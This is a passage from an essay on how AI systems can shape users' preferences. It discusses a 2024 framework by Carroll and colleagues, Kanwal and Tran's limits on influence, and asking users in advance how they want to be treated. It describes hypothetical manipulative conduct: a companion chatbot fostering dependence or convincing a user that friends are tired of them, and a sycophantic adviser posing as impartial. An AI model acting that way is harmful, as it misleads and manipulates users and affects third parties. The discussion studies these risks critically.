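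*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a mathematical framework for this problem that Micah Carroll and colleagues published in 2024. The framework treats a person's preferences as part of the world that an AI system can change. Under it, different training methods implicitly favour the person's preferences at different times. Recommendation systems that maximise engagement favour immediate wants, while RLHF favours the judgements people make after the interaction.

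Imagine someone deciding whether to spend a year with a companion chatbot. The numbers are made up.

| Option | Value by the user's present preferences | Value by the preferences the user would have after a year with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A year with the chatbot | 3 | 9 |
| A year without it | 7 | 4 |

The user wouldn't choose the chatbot now but would be glad of it afterwards. The same four numbers could describe a year of music lessons for someone who finds classical music tedious and would come to love it. Many people would welcome the change in the student but worry about the change in the chatbot user, and no rule that uses only these numbers can distinguish the two cases.

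Carroll and colleagues consider a cautious rule that permits a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. The rule forbids the chatbot, because 3 is less than 7, but it also forbids the music lessons for the same reason. Doing nothing always passes, so the rule may recommend it very often.

Kanwal and Tran think that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, and propose limits on how they do it. One of their conditions is reflective endorsement, which requires that people be reasonably content with what happened when they judge it by their final preferences. The companion chatbot meets this condition easily, having shaped those preferences itself. A second condition therefore limits its influence:

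sum over time of d(preferences with the system, preferences under a baseline) ≤ B,

where d measures how far apart two sets of preferences are and B is the most influence allowed in total. There is also a limit on the gap at any one time. Suppose that a user would normally want to spend one evening a week with the chatbot, but wants two after the first month, three after the second and five after the third. The gaps are 1, 2 and 4, which add up to 7. If the limits were 3 at any one time and 6 in total, the chatbot would break both.

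Someone has to choose the baseline and the limits. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system the baseline might be a human tutor, so that ordinary learning doesn't count as excessive influence. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for someone with an addiction, because helping them recover would count as interference.

A further condition is that the system must not make people more mistaken about facts that shape their preferences. This can separate some cases that the table can't. The companion chatbot would fail if it convinced the user that their friends were tired of them, while honest music lessons would pass. The condition would also rule out a sycophantic adviser that users mistake for an impartial one. But a chatbot that made someone dependent without misleading them would pass, so this condition can't replace the limit on influence. Kanwal and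 Tran offer a framework for further work and haven't tested it on users.

### Asking users in advance

All of these proposals let a developer overrule a satisfied user, which defenders of consumer choice would call paternalistic. Developers could respond by asking users beforehand, when they are calm, how they want the system to treat them. The party guest could ask the host on arrival to keep the crisps in the kitchen, and a chatbot user could ask for blunt advice or for a reminder to stop after half an hour. If the chatbot later disappoints the user by doing this, it is still following the user's own wishes. OpenAI moved some way towards this after the GPT-4o update by promising a choice of default personalities and more control over the model's behaviour.

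Such a choice may not last, however. Under the *Model Spec*, a user's later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one, so someone who asks for blunt advice in the morning and reassurance at midnight will get reassurance. That is right if the person has changed their mind, but it defeats the purpose if they asked for bluntness because they expected to want reassurance at midnight. The midnight request may be worded the same way in both cases. A developer could let users decide in advance how hard their settings should be to change, for example by delaying any change until the next day.

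Users may also choose badly in advance, because they may not know what a year of flattery is like or may underestimate how much they will enjoy a charming chatbot. A developer could ask them again after a few months, when they know more, but by then the chatbot may have influenced their answer. Asking both times at least shows the developer where the answers differ.

Advance permission also covers only the person who gives it. After a quarrel with a friend, someone might ask a chatbot only for comfort, knowing it will take their side. Their permission answers the charge of paternalism, and perhaps that of deception too. But the friend waiting for an apology never agreed to this, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, supportive advice made an apology less likely.
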